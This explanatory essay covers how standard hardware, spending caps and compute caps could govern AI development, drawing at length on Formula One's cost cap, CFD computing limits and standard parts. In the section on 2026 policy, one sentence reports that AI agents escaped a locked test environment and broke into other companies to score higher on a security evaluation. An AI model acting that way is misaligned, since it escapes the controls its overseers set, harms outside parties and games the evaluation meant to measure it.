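# Standard hardware and spending caps as tools for governing AI compute

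## What does it mean to standardise or cap AI compute?

Rules that require standard hardware or cap spending keep a contest from being decided by who can spend the most. Motor racing series have made teams buy the same parts, football leagues have limited what clubs may spend, and after the First World War the naval powers agreed to limit the size and number of their warships. Some people now want similar rules for artificial intelligence, where a few companies spend enormous sums training ever more capable models. Most of that money goes into compute, which means the chips used to train and run AI models and the processing those chips do.

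### Why developers buy so much compute

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, and training means adjusting those numbers until the model predicts its training text well. The text arrives in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of one. For every token the chips run a calculation through the parameters, compare the prediction with the real text, and work backwards to find out how each parameter should change. Engineers usually reckon six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, which gives a simple estimate:

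training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as a single multiplication. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens of text takes about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, at roughly six FLOP per parameter per token. An AI chip (a processor built for this arithmetic, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs) that sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need about 950 years to do this. Ten thousand such chips, wired together, would need about five weeks.

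For several years, a bigger run of this kind was the surest way to get a better model. Developers have since found other ways, such as adding further rounds of training after the first and letting a model work longer on each question, but these also use chips. Developers also need chips for the experiments that precede a large run and for serving customers.

Rivalry then pushes the amounts up. Suppose two frontier developers (companies training models at or near the highest capability reached so far) are evenly matched, and each is considering doubling its compute. Doubling gives a developer a lead if its rival doesn't double, and keeps it from falling behind if its rival does. Each therefore doubles its compute regardless of what it expects the other to do, and they end up evenly matched again, both with less money. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's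 dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to AI, on the grounds that everyone may be safer if all developers slow down together, but any developer that slows down alone risks defeat.

After first-quarter earnings, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned a combined $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). In July, Amazon raised its plan to about $220 billion, according to Fortune's *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year* (2026), and Alphabet, Google's parent, raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again* (2026). These totals overstate spending on AI because they also cover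 warehouses and offices. Even so, Axios called the AI buildout the most expensive infrastructure bet in history and estimated that roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on it, which gives many people a reason to dislike a slowdown.

The comparison with sport is limited because extra spending on AI compute affects people outside the competition. Hardly anyone outside racing is better or worse off when two teams each get a tenth of a second faster. The extra spending is not simply waste when two AI developers double their compute, because customers may get better models. Everybody also gets whatever dangers come with those models.

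### Three tools

In a village soapbox race, families build carts and roll them down a hill. If the richer families spent more every year, the organisers would have three obvious remedies.

They could choose one set of wheels and make every family use it. That is a **standard part**: a component that every competitor must use in the same form. They could let families make their own wheels but forbid any more than 30 centimetres across. That is a **restricted design**, a rule that leaves competitors to build their own component but limits its features or performance. Or they could ignore the wheels and rule that no family may spend more than $100 on its cart this year. That is a **cost cap**, a limit on the money a competitor may spend on defined activities in a period. ("Defined activities" hides plenty of trouble. Does the paint count? Does an uncle's unpaid work?)

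A milder rule would fix only the thickness of the axle and allow any wheel that fits it. This is an interface standard, an agreed way for parts from different makers to connect. It lets several shops compete to sell wheels, whereas requiring everyone to use one shop's wheel gives that shop all the village's business.

In AI, a standard part would be a chip that every developer had to use, or a common training stack, meaning the networking, compilers, frameworks and training code between the chips and the finished model. A restricted design might limit how fast a chip exchanges data with neighbouring chips. A cost cap would limit how much a developer spends on training in a year.

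It is tempting to treat a limit on money as a limit on compute. But if the price of wood halves, $100 buys twice as much cart. A **compute cap** works differently: it limits the quantity of compute a developer may own or use for a purpose, whatever the price. The difference is easier to see with one more term. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, so

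effective compute = dollars spent × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

A cost cap limits spending, while a compute cap limits total operations, which equal spending multiplied by operations per dollar. Neither limits algorithmic efficiency. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes how better algorithms gradually reduce the compute that a given level of capability requires. Suppose, for illustration, that in one year operations per dollar rise by 40% and algorithmic efficiency doubles. A developer at the limit of its cost cap ends the year with 2.8 times the effective compute it had before, while one at the limit of its compute cap ends with twice as much. The compute cap therefore restricts capability more, but it doesn't stop a rich company from outbidding a poor one for researchers or data.

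A tax, by contrast, makes each additional unit of compute more expensive but lets buyers decide how much to use. The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, would combine a tax with a cap, taxing research compute progressively up to a certain total and allowing none beyond it. Other proposals would limit only what compute is used for. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the example of a company cutting the share of its compute devoted to making models more capable from 66% to 20%.

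### Caps and thresholds

A compute cap forbids using more than a set amount of compute. A **compute threshold** is an amount above which duties such as reporting or testing apply, without a ban. The two are easy to confuse because both are written into rules as a number of FLOP.

The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known threshold. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses what the law calls systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The imaginary model above, at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, would just exceed the threshold. Its developer could still train and sell it, but would have to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The developer could also argue that this particular model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold.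 *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) describes EU and US thresholds as triggers for reporting, capability evaluations and incident monitoring.

FLOP is a practical measure for regulating AI risk because developers can estimate it before a training run begins, long before anyone can test the model. It is only a rough guide to risk, though. *Training Compute Thresholds* concedes that some models trained with a great deal of compute pose little concern and some trained with little compute could be dangerous. This error is tolerable for a threshold, since the developer of a harmless model above it only has to do some testing and paperwork. A cap at the same number would prohibit the harmless model and still allow the dangerous small one. The case for a threshold at some number of FLOP therefore does not justify a cap at that number.

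In practice, a threshold can act like a cap if a developer keeps its runs just below 10^25 to avoid the duties. Some proposals also bar a developer from passing a certain level of capability until it has shown adequate safeguards. People call these levels "thresholds" too, although they are much closer to a ban than the European threshold is.

### Cheaper competition or slower progress?

If the village organisers are worried about family budgets, a standard wheel bought in bulk is a good solution. But if they are worried that the carts have become so fast that one may hit the crowd, the same wheel may make things much worse, because a good wheel with proper bearings will make even the worst carts faster and leave every family with money to spend on the rest of the cart.

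The same confusion could arise in AI. One aim is to make competition cheaper, so that companies stop wasting money to keep up with each other, and another is to slow the growth of capabilities, so that safety work can keep pace. A common training stack could serve the first aim but undermine the second. If it halves the cost of a training run, a developer with an unchanged budget can afford two runs instead of one. Whether the developer spends the savings on competing further depends on what other constraints it faces.

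Slowing down does not always save money, either. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 and said this came at a "real competitive cost". But UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a Chinese-language article, reports Semafor editor Reed Albergotti's view that a slower race would suit the developers, because each new generation of models costs so much more than the last. The same article reports that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down. Nvidia sells the chips, so fewer new models would mean fewer orders.

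### How slowing AI became a policy question in 2026

Calls to pause AI go back at least to 2023, and in 2026 they began to come from inside AI companies. On 4 June Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies to try to score higher on a security evaluation.

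A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which lists 1,171 signatories. The Business Times covered it that day in *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. Their argument is again the prisoner's dilemma, in which each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not say what the tools should be. Shivam points out in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* that they did not ask anyone to pause. Some of them warned against a system that favoured a few large companies over smaller ones.

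Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of the signatories, went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that a slowdown had made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers. He had changed his mind because of the July break-ins and AI's growing part in building the next generation of AI, which the field calls recursive self-improvement. He proposed outside evaluators embedded in each company, then common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments. He also conceded that some coordination between companies would need government support for legal reasons; an agreement among competitors to slow down can look much like a cartel.

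Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that an unchecked race for market share was likely to produce the worst outcomes, but was less favourable because the man proposing the rules ran the company that was winning. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thought the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely in any case.

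On 30 November both companies published new statements. Anthropic had delayed the first and largest stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model to improve its successors. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wanted a law and suggested that it set an initial wait of 60 to 90 days. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests perhaps nine months. Amodei also admitted that leading the field in order to set a good example speeds it up. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, saw this as a reason to doubt the whole strategy.

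In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with proof of safeguards before each further step. They also asked for shared safety standards, meaning rules of conduct and not common chips or software, so that cautious developers would not lose out to hasty ones. Representative Greg Casar answered that slowing down was not enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes him promoting a bill, written with Senator Bernie Sanders, to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

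Neither company made a cap on money or chips its main proposal. Amodei considered limits on computing power but preferred capability thresholds, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. But capability is hard to measure, while chips and dollars can be counted, and other industries have decades of experience with limiting what competitors buy and spend. Their experience bears on whether standard parts and caps limit the race or move power to whoever supplies the standard. In the village race, if every family must buy its wheels from one shop, the families may spend less, but the shopkeeper decides the price and quality of the wheels and who gets them first.

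## Did Formula One's limits on money and computing contain costs?

Each Formula One team designs and builds its own car, and car companies own some of the teams. Every season the teams compete for one championship and their drivers for another. The sport's governing body, the Fédération Internationale de l'Automobile (FIA), requires teams to use a few standard parts, such as a common electronic control unit, and restricts the design of nearly everything else. It has capped each team's spending since 2021. It has limited the computing that teams may use to design the outside of their cars for even longer, so Formula One has years of experience with something close to a compute cap.

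The FIA introduced the cost cap to keep the championship viable and bring the teams' performance closer together, according to its *Cost Cap Administration* page. Making the cars slower was not the aim. The teams approved the rules unanimously, and even the richest could accept a cut because their nearest rivals had to make it too.

### What counts as spending

The FIA's *Financial Regulations (F1 Teams)* (2026) set the limit at $215 million a year, subject to adjustment for inflation. That sum covers a season of up to 24 races, and each further race adds $1.8 million. A team may divide the money however it likes between, say, a new front wing and twenty more engineers. To find out whether it has complied, it calculates its relevant costs:

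relevant costs = total costs − excluded costs ± adjustments

A team's total costs are those of the companies that do its racing work. The companies it reports on must account for at least 98% of its Formula One costs, and it must add whatever the other companies in its group spent on its racing, so it can't hide the cost of a wing in a sister company's accounts.

The spending cap has 27 exclusions. The large ones include the drivers' pay, the pay of the three other best-paid people, marketing, property, legal work, interest, corporate tax, travel to races, and engines up to a maximum price. Among the small ones is up to $1.2 million for staff entertainment, provided that the team invites all staff on much the same terms.

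Some exclusions protect things that nobody wants teams to economise on, such as safety and parental leave. Others let teams keep bidding against each other without limit for the same driver, or for the same star designer if he would be among the three best-paid people at either team.

Most of the adjustments are meant to stop accounting tricks. If a team buys a part from a related company below fair value, it must count the fair value. It must count research spending in the year it does the research and can't spread it over later years. A spare part counts in the year the team first uses it. Another adjustment, for local wages, helps Audi's team because the team employs people in Switzerland.

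### From $175 million to $215 million

Before the pandemic, Formula One planned a cap of $175 million. According to Autosport's *All to know about the F1 cost cap*, the sport lowered the 2021 figure to $145 million after COVID-19 disrupted the 2020 season and left some teams desperate for money. The base cap fell to $140 million in 2022 and $135 million in 2023, where it stayed until 2025.

Formula One's cost cap rose from $135 million in 2025 to $215 million in 2026. In *What is the F1 cost cap and why has it gone up?*, Barretto (2026) calls the change "roughly neutral" because the cap now covers costs that it used to leave out. He writes for Formula One's own website, so he is not an independent source, but part of the explanation is easy to check. The 2025 figure covered only 21 races, and teams were allowed another $1.8 million for each of the three remaining races, which brought the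 limit to $140.4 million before inflation. The 2026 figure covers all 24 races, so $5.4 million of the $80 million rise comes only from a change in how the FIA counts races.

Inflation explains another part of the increase. If, for illustration, inflation adjustments had already raised the 2025 limit by 20%, it would have stood at about $168 million, and the wider scope would have to account for the other $47 million or so. Barretto describes two changes that could do this. Teams used to have a separate equipment allowance of $36 million over any four years, or $9 million a year on average. The FIA abolished it and now counts depreciation, the yearly loss in the equipment's value, under the cap. Teams could also exclude part of an engineer's pay if he spent part of his week on something other than racing. Now his whole salary generally counts if he does any work on the team's car, though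 the FIA makes exceptions for people who also work on such things as engines or parts for other teams. Health and safety costs and catering, however, no longer count toward the cap.

None of this gives a dollar figure for the wider scope, and no single figure would fit every team. Teams whose engineers had always worked full time on racing had little extra to count and gained room to spend, while teams that shared many engineers with other projects had much more to count and may have lost room. At best, the change was neutral on average. The increase from $135 million to $215 million therefore doesn't mean that the cap became 59% looser.

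### Reports and penalties

Each team sends the FIA its figures for the previous calendar year by 31 March, with an assessment by the firm that audits its accounts. The team's principal, chief executive, finance chief and technical director all sign declarations that the figures are complete and accurate. The FIA's cap officials review the figures. They can hire their own auditors, compare teams' figures to find anomalies, demand documents and follow up complaints from rivals. Teams must keep five years of records, including emails.

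The FIA calls an overspend minor if it is less than 2% of the cap and material if it is 2% or more, which is $4.3 million on a cap of $215 million. (The threshold used to be 5%.) The officials can settle a minor case by agreement if the team admits the breach. In a settlement, they can fine the team, reprimand it, limit its aerodynamic testing or lower its cap in later years, but they can't take away championship points. A panel of independent judges can take away points for a minor overspend and must do so for a material one. It can also exclude the team from the championship.

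### The Red Bull case

In the first full review, which covered the 2021 season, Williams missed the deadline for its paperwork, admitted it and paid $25,000, according to *How the FIA cost cap story unfolded*. On 10 October 2022, the day after Red Bull's Max Verstappen won the 2022 drivers' championship, the FIA announced that Aston Martin had committed a procedural breach and that Red Bull had overspent in 2021.

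Autosport's *Full FIA report on Red Bull F1 cost cap breach and penalty* reproduces the settlement. Red Bull had reported costs of £114,293,000 against a cap of £118,036,000, which left it £3.7 million to spare. The FIA found that it had wrongly left out £5,607,000. That brought its costs to £119,900,000, which exceeded the cap by £1,864,000, or 1.6%. (Autosport's general guide to the cap gives the overspend as 5%, but 5% was then the upper limit for a minor breach.)

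The missing money came from thirteen items, including catering, bonuses, social security contributions, apprenticeship levies, travel, maintenance, spare parts, the use of engines, the gain on some equipment the team had sold, and a clerical error in charges from Red Bull's own engine company. The FIA acknowledged that Red Bull had mishandled a tax credit worth £1,431,348, and that with the correct treatment the overspend would have been £432,652, or 0.37% of the cap. The mishandled credit therefore accounted for about three-quarters of the overspend.

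Red Bull accepted a $7 million fine, agreed to pay the FIA's costs and had its aerodynamic testing allowance cut by 10% for twelve months. The FIA (2022) acknowledged that the team had cooperated and that there was no evidence of bad faith.

The fine was roughly three times the overspend, but under the current regulations fines fall outside the cap, so a team with a rich owner can pay one without spending less on its car. An owner can't buy back lost testing hours, yet Red Bull still won 21 of the 22 races in 2023, while it was serving most of its testing cut. The settlement came more than ten months after the 2021 season had ended, and Verstappen kept the title he had won that year. A slow audit can work in a sport that starts a new season every March, but it would work less well in a contest where one early lead might decide the outcome.

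Since then, the FIA has found no team over the cap in any season through 2024. Two engine makers, Renault and Honda, settled procedural breaches for 2023. Autosport reports that every team and engine maker met its cap for 2024, though Aston Martin had to pay a small administrative fee for signing off its paperwork late. One overspend in four seasons could mean that teams follow the rules or that they have learned to account for their spending cleverly, and the published findings don't show which. The reviews also take a lot of work, and in 2025 the FIA's president, Mohammed Ben Sulayem, publicly questioned whether the cap was worth the trouble.

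### Did it save money?

The FIA keeps the teams' detailed returns confidential, so outsiders have to estimate savings from company accounts that mix capped and uncapped costs. The cap probably did affect the richest teams. Even by its own mistaken figures, Red Bull spent 97% of its limit in 2021, and teams don't usually stop just below a limit by coincidence. Autosport's *How F1's level playing field rules have impacted computer chip choices*, written when the cap was $140 million, describes the leading manufacturers as struggling to stay within it. They had become more selective about improvements to their cars, where they would once have added every one they found. This selectiveness is also the best sign that the cap slowed development a little. The cap saved nothing for teams that had always spent less than it allowed.

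The sport's finances have improved. Many teams that once struggled to stay in business now break even or make a profit, and a share sale in September 2025 valued McLaren at $4.1 billion, far above its value before the cap, according to Autosport. The cap is probably not the only reason, because the sport was also becoming much more popular and a new commercial agreement in 2021 shared the prize money more evenly.

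Suppose a team earns $300 million a year and spends all of it because its rivals do the same. The sport then becomes more popular, and the team's income rises to $400 million. Without a cap, the team and its rivals would probably put most of their extra money into their cars, and they would all finish about where they had before, no richer. With a cap, much of the money goes to the owner, or to a driver who negotiates higher pay. Popularity brings in the extra $100 million, and the cap largely determines who keeps it. McLaren's valuation therefore doesn't measure how much the cap saved, since it also reflects a buyer's guess about future audiences and prize money.

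It is even harder to tell whether the cap made the racing closer. In 2022 the FIA introduced new design rules, partly so that cars could follow each other more closely, and every team had to start again with a new design. Red Bull dominated in 2023, the third season under the cap, and McLaren won the teams' championship in 2024. The cap could reasonably be expected to work slowly, because the knowledge and equipment that a rich team bought in 2019 were still useful years later. But teams also tend to converge whenever the design rules stay the same for a few years, since everyone copies the fastest car. Because so much changed between 2021 and 2022, comparing lap times before and after can't separate the effect of the cap from the effects of the other changes. The case that the cap restrained the richest teams and helped owners keep their revenue is much stronger than the case that it produced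 closer racing.

### Where the money could go instead

A limit on only some kinds of spending gives competitors a reason to spend more on the others. The 2021 cap did not cover engine development, so in 2023 the FIA introduced a separate cap for engine makers of $95 million a year plus inflation. In 2026 it raised this cap to $190 million and again expanded the costs it covered. Newcomers got extra allowances. Barretto also describes financial and technical relief for makers of underperforming engines, who could otherwise do little to catch up because the FIA locks engine designs.

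The FIA has to keep closing possible loopholes in the cap. For example, a company might write off a machine early, so that its cost fell outside the new cap, and then go on using it. The FIA therefore makes teams add back such write-offs from 2023 to 2025 if they use the equipment for racing from 2026 onwards. Teams may also exclude up to $1.5 million for disaster recovery, including spare computers and copies of their data. But the spare computers must stay idle until a disaster such as a fire or a cyberattack, since otherwise a team could acquire a second computing centre and call it a backup. These clauses don't prove that any team tried either method, but they show which loopholes the FIA anticipated and why the rules for a simple spending limit now take more than 60 pages.

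### The limit on simulation

Much of a Formula One car's speed depends on how air flows around it. A team can study this by testing a scale model in a wind tunnel or by using computational fluid dynamics (CFD), in which software divides the air around a simulated car into small cells and calculates how the air moves through them. A richer team could once test far more shapes by buying more tunnel time and computers.

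The teams first restricted aerodynamic testing by agreement among themselves. The FIA then wrote a limit into its 2014 rules that allowed about a third as much testing as the teams' agreement had, according to Autosport's *Formula 1's new aero restrictions for 2014*. In each eight-week period, a team could trade wind tunnel hours against computing, which the FIA measured in teraflops. A teraflop here is a speed of a trillion floating-point operations per second, whereas the FLOP in AI rules is a count of operations. ITPro's *How computing has revolutionised Formula 1* puts the limit at 30 teraflops and says teams had to use ordinary processors (CPUs) rather than GPUs.

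For 2021 the FIA separated the two allowances, so that a team could no longer trade one for the other. It also replaced the teraflop. Under the FIA's *Operational Regulations* (2026), a team now counts how many processor cores a simulation uses, for how long, and at what clock speed:

allocation unit hours = cores × seconds × clock speed in GHz ÷ 3,600

A core is one of the separate calculating units on a processor, and its clock speed in gigahertz (GHz) is the number of cycles, in billions, that it completes each second. If a team runs a simulation on 1,000 cores at 3 GHz for 10 hours, the run uses 1,000 × 3 × 10 = 30,000 allocation unit hours. The basic allowance is 6 million allocation unit hours for each of the year's six testing periods, which is enough for 200 such runs. The same allowance could run about 1,490 of these cores continuously for eight weeks.

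The FIA gives successful teams less than the basic allowance and unsuccessful teams more. The champions receive 70%, and each lower place adds five percentage points, up to 115% for the team in tenth place or a new team. The champions could therefore repeat the example run 140 times and the tenth-placed team 230 times. The FIA recalculates the shares halfway through the year from the current standings. The same percentages apply to a basic allowance of 320 wind-tunnel runs and 2,000 new shapes for simulation in each period. When the FIA punished Red Bull, it reduced the team's percentage by a tenth, so a champion's 70% would become 63%.

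The sliding scale holds back the leading team and helps the others catch up, which suits a sport whose organizers want close finishes. It doesn't necessarily reduce total testing. The ten teams get between 70% and 115% of the basic allowance, or 92.5% on average, and the FIA could restore the missing 7.5% by raising that allowance.

The limits on wind-tunnel testing and computing are enforced faster than the spending cap, for which enforcement can take until the following October. Teams report within 14 days of the end of each period, and the FIA sends independent inspectors from time to time. A team that exceeds a limit loses at least ten times the excess from later allowances. In the FIA's example, a team that makes 325 wind-tunnel runs against a limit of 320 can make only 270 in the next period.

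Teams can still learn more from the same allowance because the formula counts only the solver, the program that calculates the airflow. Preparing the models and processing the results, which can include machine learning, uses no allocation units. Teams could also once simulate older cars without restriction, according to Digital Engineering, which quoted a member of one team who wished for a second computing cluster to run unrestricted simulations. The FIA now allows such work only on shapes that a team simulated more than 30 months ago, and only to improve the team's methods.

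### Buying chips to suit the rule

The FIA's old limit on teraflops counted each processor's theoretical peak, the speed it would reach if every part of it calculated without pause. Airflow simulations rarely get near that peak because they keep waiting for data from memory. Calculations that a team's chips never performed therefore counted against its allowance.

High Power Media's *CFD* worked through the numbers for a team with an allowance of 20 teraflops. An ordinary six-core processor of the time had a theoretical peak of 0.1224 teraflops, so the team could use 163 of them. If a manufacturer altered the chip so that it lost 25% of its theoretical speed but only 5% of its real speed in a simulation, the team could use 217 of the altered chips, which would do as much work as 206 ordinary ones. The team would gain about a quarter more computing without breaking any rule.

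In the early 2010s the processor maker AMD built a custom version of its Opteron 6276 for Ferrari, nicknamed Fangio, because unused peak speed counted towards the computing limit, according to SoyaCincau's *Mercedes and AMD share how working together helped them win* (2022). The Haas team later chose AMD processors too, although Intel's were generally faster at floating-point arithmetic. TOP500's *Cray is back to selling AMD powered supercomputers* suggests that a limit of 25 teraflops was probably one reason, since it rewarded a team for getting more out of each permitted operation. The AMD chips could also move data to and from memory quickly, which helps in simulating airflow.

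Rob Lewis, who wrote the High Power Media article, complained that the limit wasn't saving money, because teams threw away good computers to buy ones that suited the rule and paid people to find ways of simulating more with less computing. Teams also fell behind other industries in some respects. Carmakers were moving on to simulations of how airflow changes over time and to software that improves a shape automatically, while most Formula One teams could not spare enough of their computing allowance for either. Otmar Szafnauer, then chief operating officer of the Force India team, told The Next Platform that he hoped the limit would go, for the good of the sport and of simulation generally. Both men had an interest in more simulation, but the incentive they disliked follows directly from the formula.

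The FIA's new unit changed which chips were worth buying. The allowance now counts cores, seconds and clock speed, but not the number of operations a core can do in each cycle, so teams want each core to do as much as possible per cycle. The altered chip in Lewis's example would be a bad purchase under the new formula, since it would use just as much allowance per core and do 5% less work. Simon Williams of Mercedes described almost exactly this aim when he told Autosport why the team had bought a new generation of AMD processors in 2020, with the 2021 rules in mind. They ran the team's simulations 20% faster, while a new generation of chips usually brought a gain of one or two percent. AMD has used the purchase as a customer case study, so the 20% figure may be slightly overstated.

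Williams also had to consider price, because computers for simulation were about to fall under the cost cap. Lewis had suggested that a limit on money would push teams towards useful, good-value machines, and the Mercedes purchase is some evidence for this. Mercedes bought a commercial processor for its combination of speed, price and size, and expected to keep it for three years. It isn't possible to tell from one purchase how much of this was due to the cost cap and how much to the new unit. Still, if only computing is limited, a rich team has reason to pay far more for a slightly more suitable chip, whereas under a spending limit it has to give up something else to do so.

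The FIA has since closed some of the gaps. Every type of computer a team declares must be available to all the other teams, which rules out another private chip like Ferrari's. A team also may not declare a clock speed below the manufacturer's standard. Without this rule, a team could deliberately slow its processors so that they wasted fewer cycles waiting for memory and did more work per unit of allowance.

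The FIA intends to make a larger change by allowing GPUs from 1 January 2028. A GPU has thousands of small cores and a CPU has a few dozen large ones, so a rule that counted every core equally would make GPUs useless to the teams. The FIA will have to decide what fraction of a CPU core each GPU core counts as. If it sets the fraction too high, teams will keep their CPUs, and if it sets it too low, they will all have to buy GPUs.

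## What happened when racing series bought the same parts from one supplier?

A cost cap limits what each team spends on designing its car, but every team still has to design one. If all the teams must buy the same part, only one company needs to design it. Suppose ten teams each spend $5 million a year on their own gearboxes, and the organisers then make them all buy a common one for $1 million a year. Together the teams save $40 million a year, provided they don't spend it on something else. But if the common gearbox breaks or its maker raises the price, the teams can't switch to another.

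Formula One has standardised only a few parts of the car. IndyCar, the American series that includes the Indianapolis 500, gives every team the same chassis (the main structure of the car). For three seasons, it let engine makers compete on the bodywork that bolts onto the chassis. NASCAR, which runs the leading American stock car series, introduced a car in 2022 whose parts come from suppliers that NASCAR chooses.

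### One engine computer for every Formula One team

A racing car's engine control unit, or ECU, is the computer that manages the engine and gearbox and records data from the car's sensors. Since 2008, all Formula One teams have had to use the same ECU. One aim was to save money. The winning bidders' announcement, carried by The Auto Channel (2006), linked the contract to the FIA's commitment to reduce costs and increase competition.

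The FIA also wanted to stop cheating. It was banning traction control, which keeps the wheels from spinning when a driver accelerates too hard, and launch control, which automates the start. A team can easily hide such software in a computer it has built itself. Cooper (2022) explains that a common unit gave the FIA a better view of what teams were doing and made the ban easier to enforce.

The FIA awarded the contract in July 2006 to McLaren Electronic Systems and Microsoft. McLaren Electronic Systems belonged to the McLaren Group, which also ran a competing team, so the other teams would have to use a rival's computer in their cars. Pitpass' *ECU deal all above board* (2006) reported speculation that the contract was a favour to McLaren's head, Ron Dennis, for helping to settle other disputes. It dismissed the idea, partly because the European Commission was watching the tender closely.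 According to Autosport's *McLaren, Microsoft confirm ECU supply*, McLaren Electronic Systems operated independently of the McLaren team and already worked with several others. Some team bosses still complained. According to RaceFans, a late change of supplier was unlikely because the unit was so complex, gathering data from more than 100 sensors and sending them to the pits throughout the race.

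The first contract covered three seasons. In 2022, the FIA invited bids again, for 2026 to 2030. That November, it extended its contract with the same company, by then called McLaren Applied, until 2030 (Butcher, 2022, *FIA extends contract for McLaren Applied to supply F1 standard ECU*). One supplier will have held the job for 23 seasons. This may be lock-in, meaning dependence on a supplier that persists because switching costs more than staying. Every engine maker has built its engines and software around the unit and would have to redo much of that work for another. But the FIA may also have kept McLaren Applied because it did the job well, and the renewals would look the same either way.

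It is hard to say how much money the common electronic unit saved, because any saving comes from electronics that the teams no longer develop and can't be worked out from the unit's price. The teams also still pay for programming. The FIA's *2026 Formula 1* (2026) technical regulations standardize the unit and the FIA's own software on it, but require each team to supply its own applications. Developers using a common AI chip would be in a similar position, with the same hardware and their own code.

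### The gearbox that the FIA decided not to standardise

In February 2019 the FIA invited bids for a standard gearbox for the 2021 to 2024 seasons. It wanted to keep gear changes as fast as they already were "at a much reduced cost", according to its *Tender Summary and Additional Tender Requirements* (2019). All teams would use the same set of gears, but each would still design the outer casing around them, because the casing affects the suspension and the airflow. The shared design could stay the same from season to season, so nobody would have to pay for continual improvements.

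In the draft contract, the FIA tried to keep a sole supplier from abusing its position. The supplier would have to offer all teams equivalent terms and show the FIA its contracts on request. It could not raise the price for any reason, and it would pay for any redesign that a rule change required. It would also test every new gearbox and give the FIA the results, so the FIA could check that no team was getting better gearboxes than the others.

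These terms protect the teams, but a bidder who can't raise the price for four years and must pay for other people's rule changes will sensibly ask for more at the start. The supplier would also have been liable for foreseeable losses if missing or defective gearboxes kept a significant number of teams from competing fully, a clause that is rarely needed when each team makes its own gearbox.

Four companies bid to supply a standard Formula 1 gearbox for 2021, but the FIA then dropped the plan. The official reasons, according to Autosport's *F1 calls off planned standard gearboxes move for 2021 cost saving*, were that teams' gearboxes had become so similar that they made little difference to performance, that a complicated new gearbox might be unreliable, and that the FIA thought it could save a similar amount in other ways. Some teams had already stopped making their own gearboxes. Formula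 1's *FIA decides against introducing standardised gearbox for 2021* notes that Alfa Romeo and Haas bought theirs from Ferrari, and Racing Point bought its from Mercedes.

The similarity of the gearboxes is an odd reason to keep them separate. If several teams pay engineers to design nearly the same gearbox, a common one would avoid the duplicated work and barely reduce variety in the sport. Similarity is a better reason if teams had also stopped spending much on improvements, because a common gearbox would then save less. The FIA didn't publish the financial data, so outsiders can't tell whether teams had stopped.

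### Other ways to share a part

Formula One has several alternatives to appointing one supplier. The Race's *F1 2022's new parts categories explained* describes four classes of part. Teams must design listed parts themselves, while the FIA appoints one company to make each standard supply part. Teams may sell transferable parts to each other, and every team can use the designs of open-source parts. The FIA has since added other classes, including parts that any approved supplier may make to the FIA's specification.

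The strictest rules apply to standard supply parts, which include the tyres and the ECU. A team must use the part exactly as the supplier specifies and can't bypass it or add a second part that does the same job. If the part is unsafe or unreliable, the team tells the supplier and the FIA and may suggest a change, but only the FIA can approve it.

Open-source parts include wheel rims, brake discs and drive shafts. A team that designs a lighter brake disc must upload the design to a server that all the teams can use, and grant them a permanent, free licence to copy and modify it. Each team also declares which version it is using, and the FIA tells the others. A team can still invent something, but it has less reason to spend heavily on an advantage that lasts only until its rivals can make the same part.

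Open-source parts let teams share knowledge without giving one supplier all the orders. Any team that finds a fault in an open-source part must tell the FIA and every other team. When the FIA first makes a part open source, each team must upload the design it used the year before, so even the weakest team can start from the best existing design.

An open-source part can still depend on one manufacturer. If a design contains a specialist supplier's secrets, the team may leave them out as long as it names the supplier and gives the other teams enough information to order the same part. That supplier may then be the only company that can make it.

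Teams trade transferable parts, which include the inside of the gearbox, more like goods in an ordinary market. A team that sells one to a rival must sell a part that it uses or has used itself. The seller recovers some of its development costs, while the buyer avoids the cost of developing the part but depends on a rival for it.

### IndyCar opens its bodywork to competition

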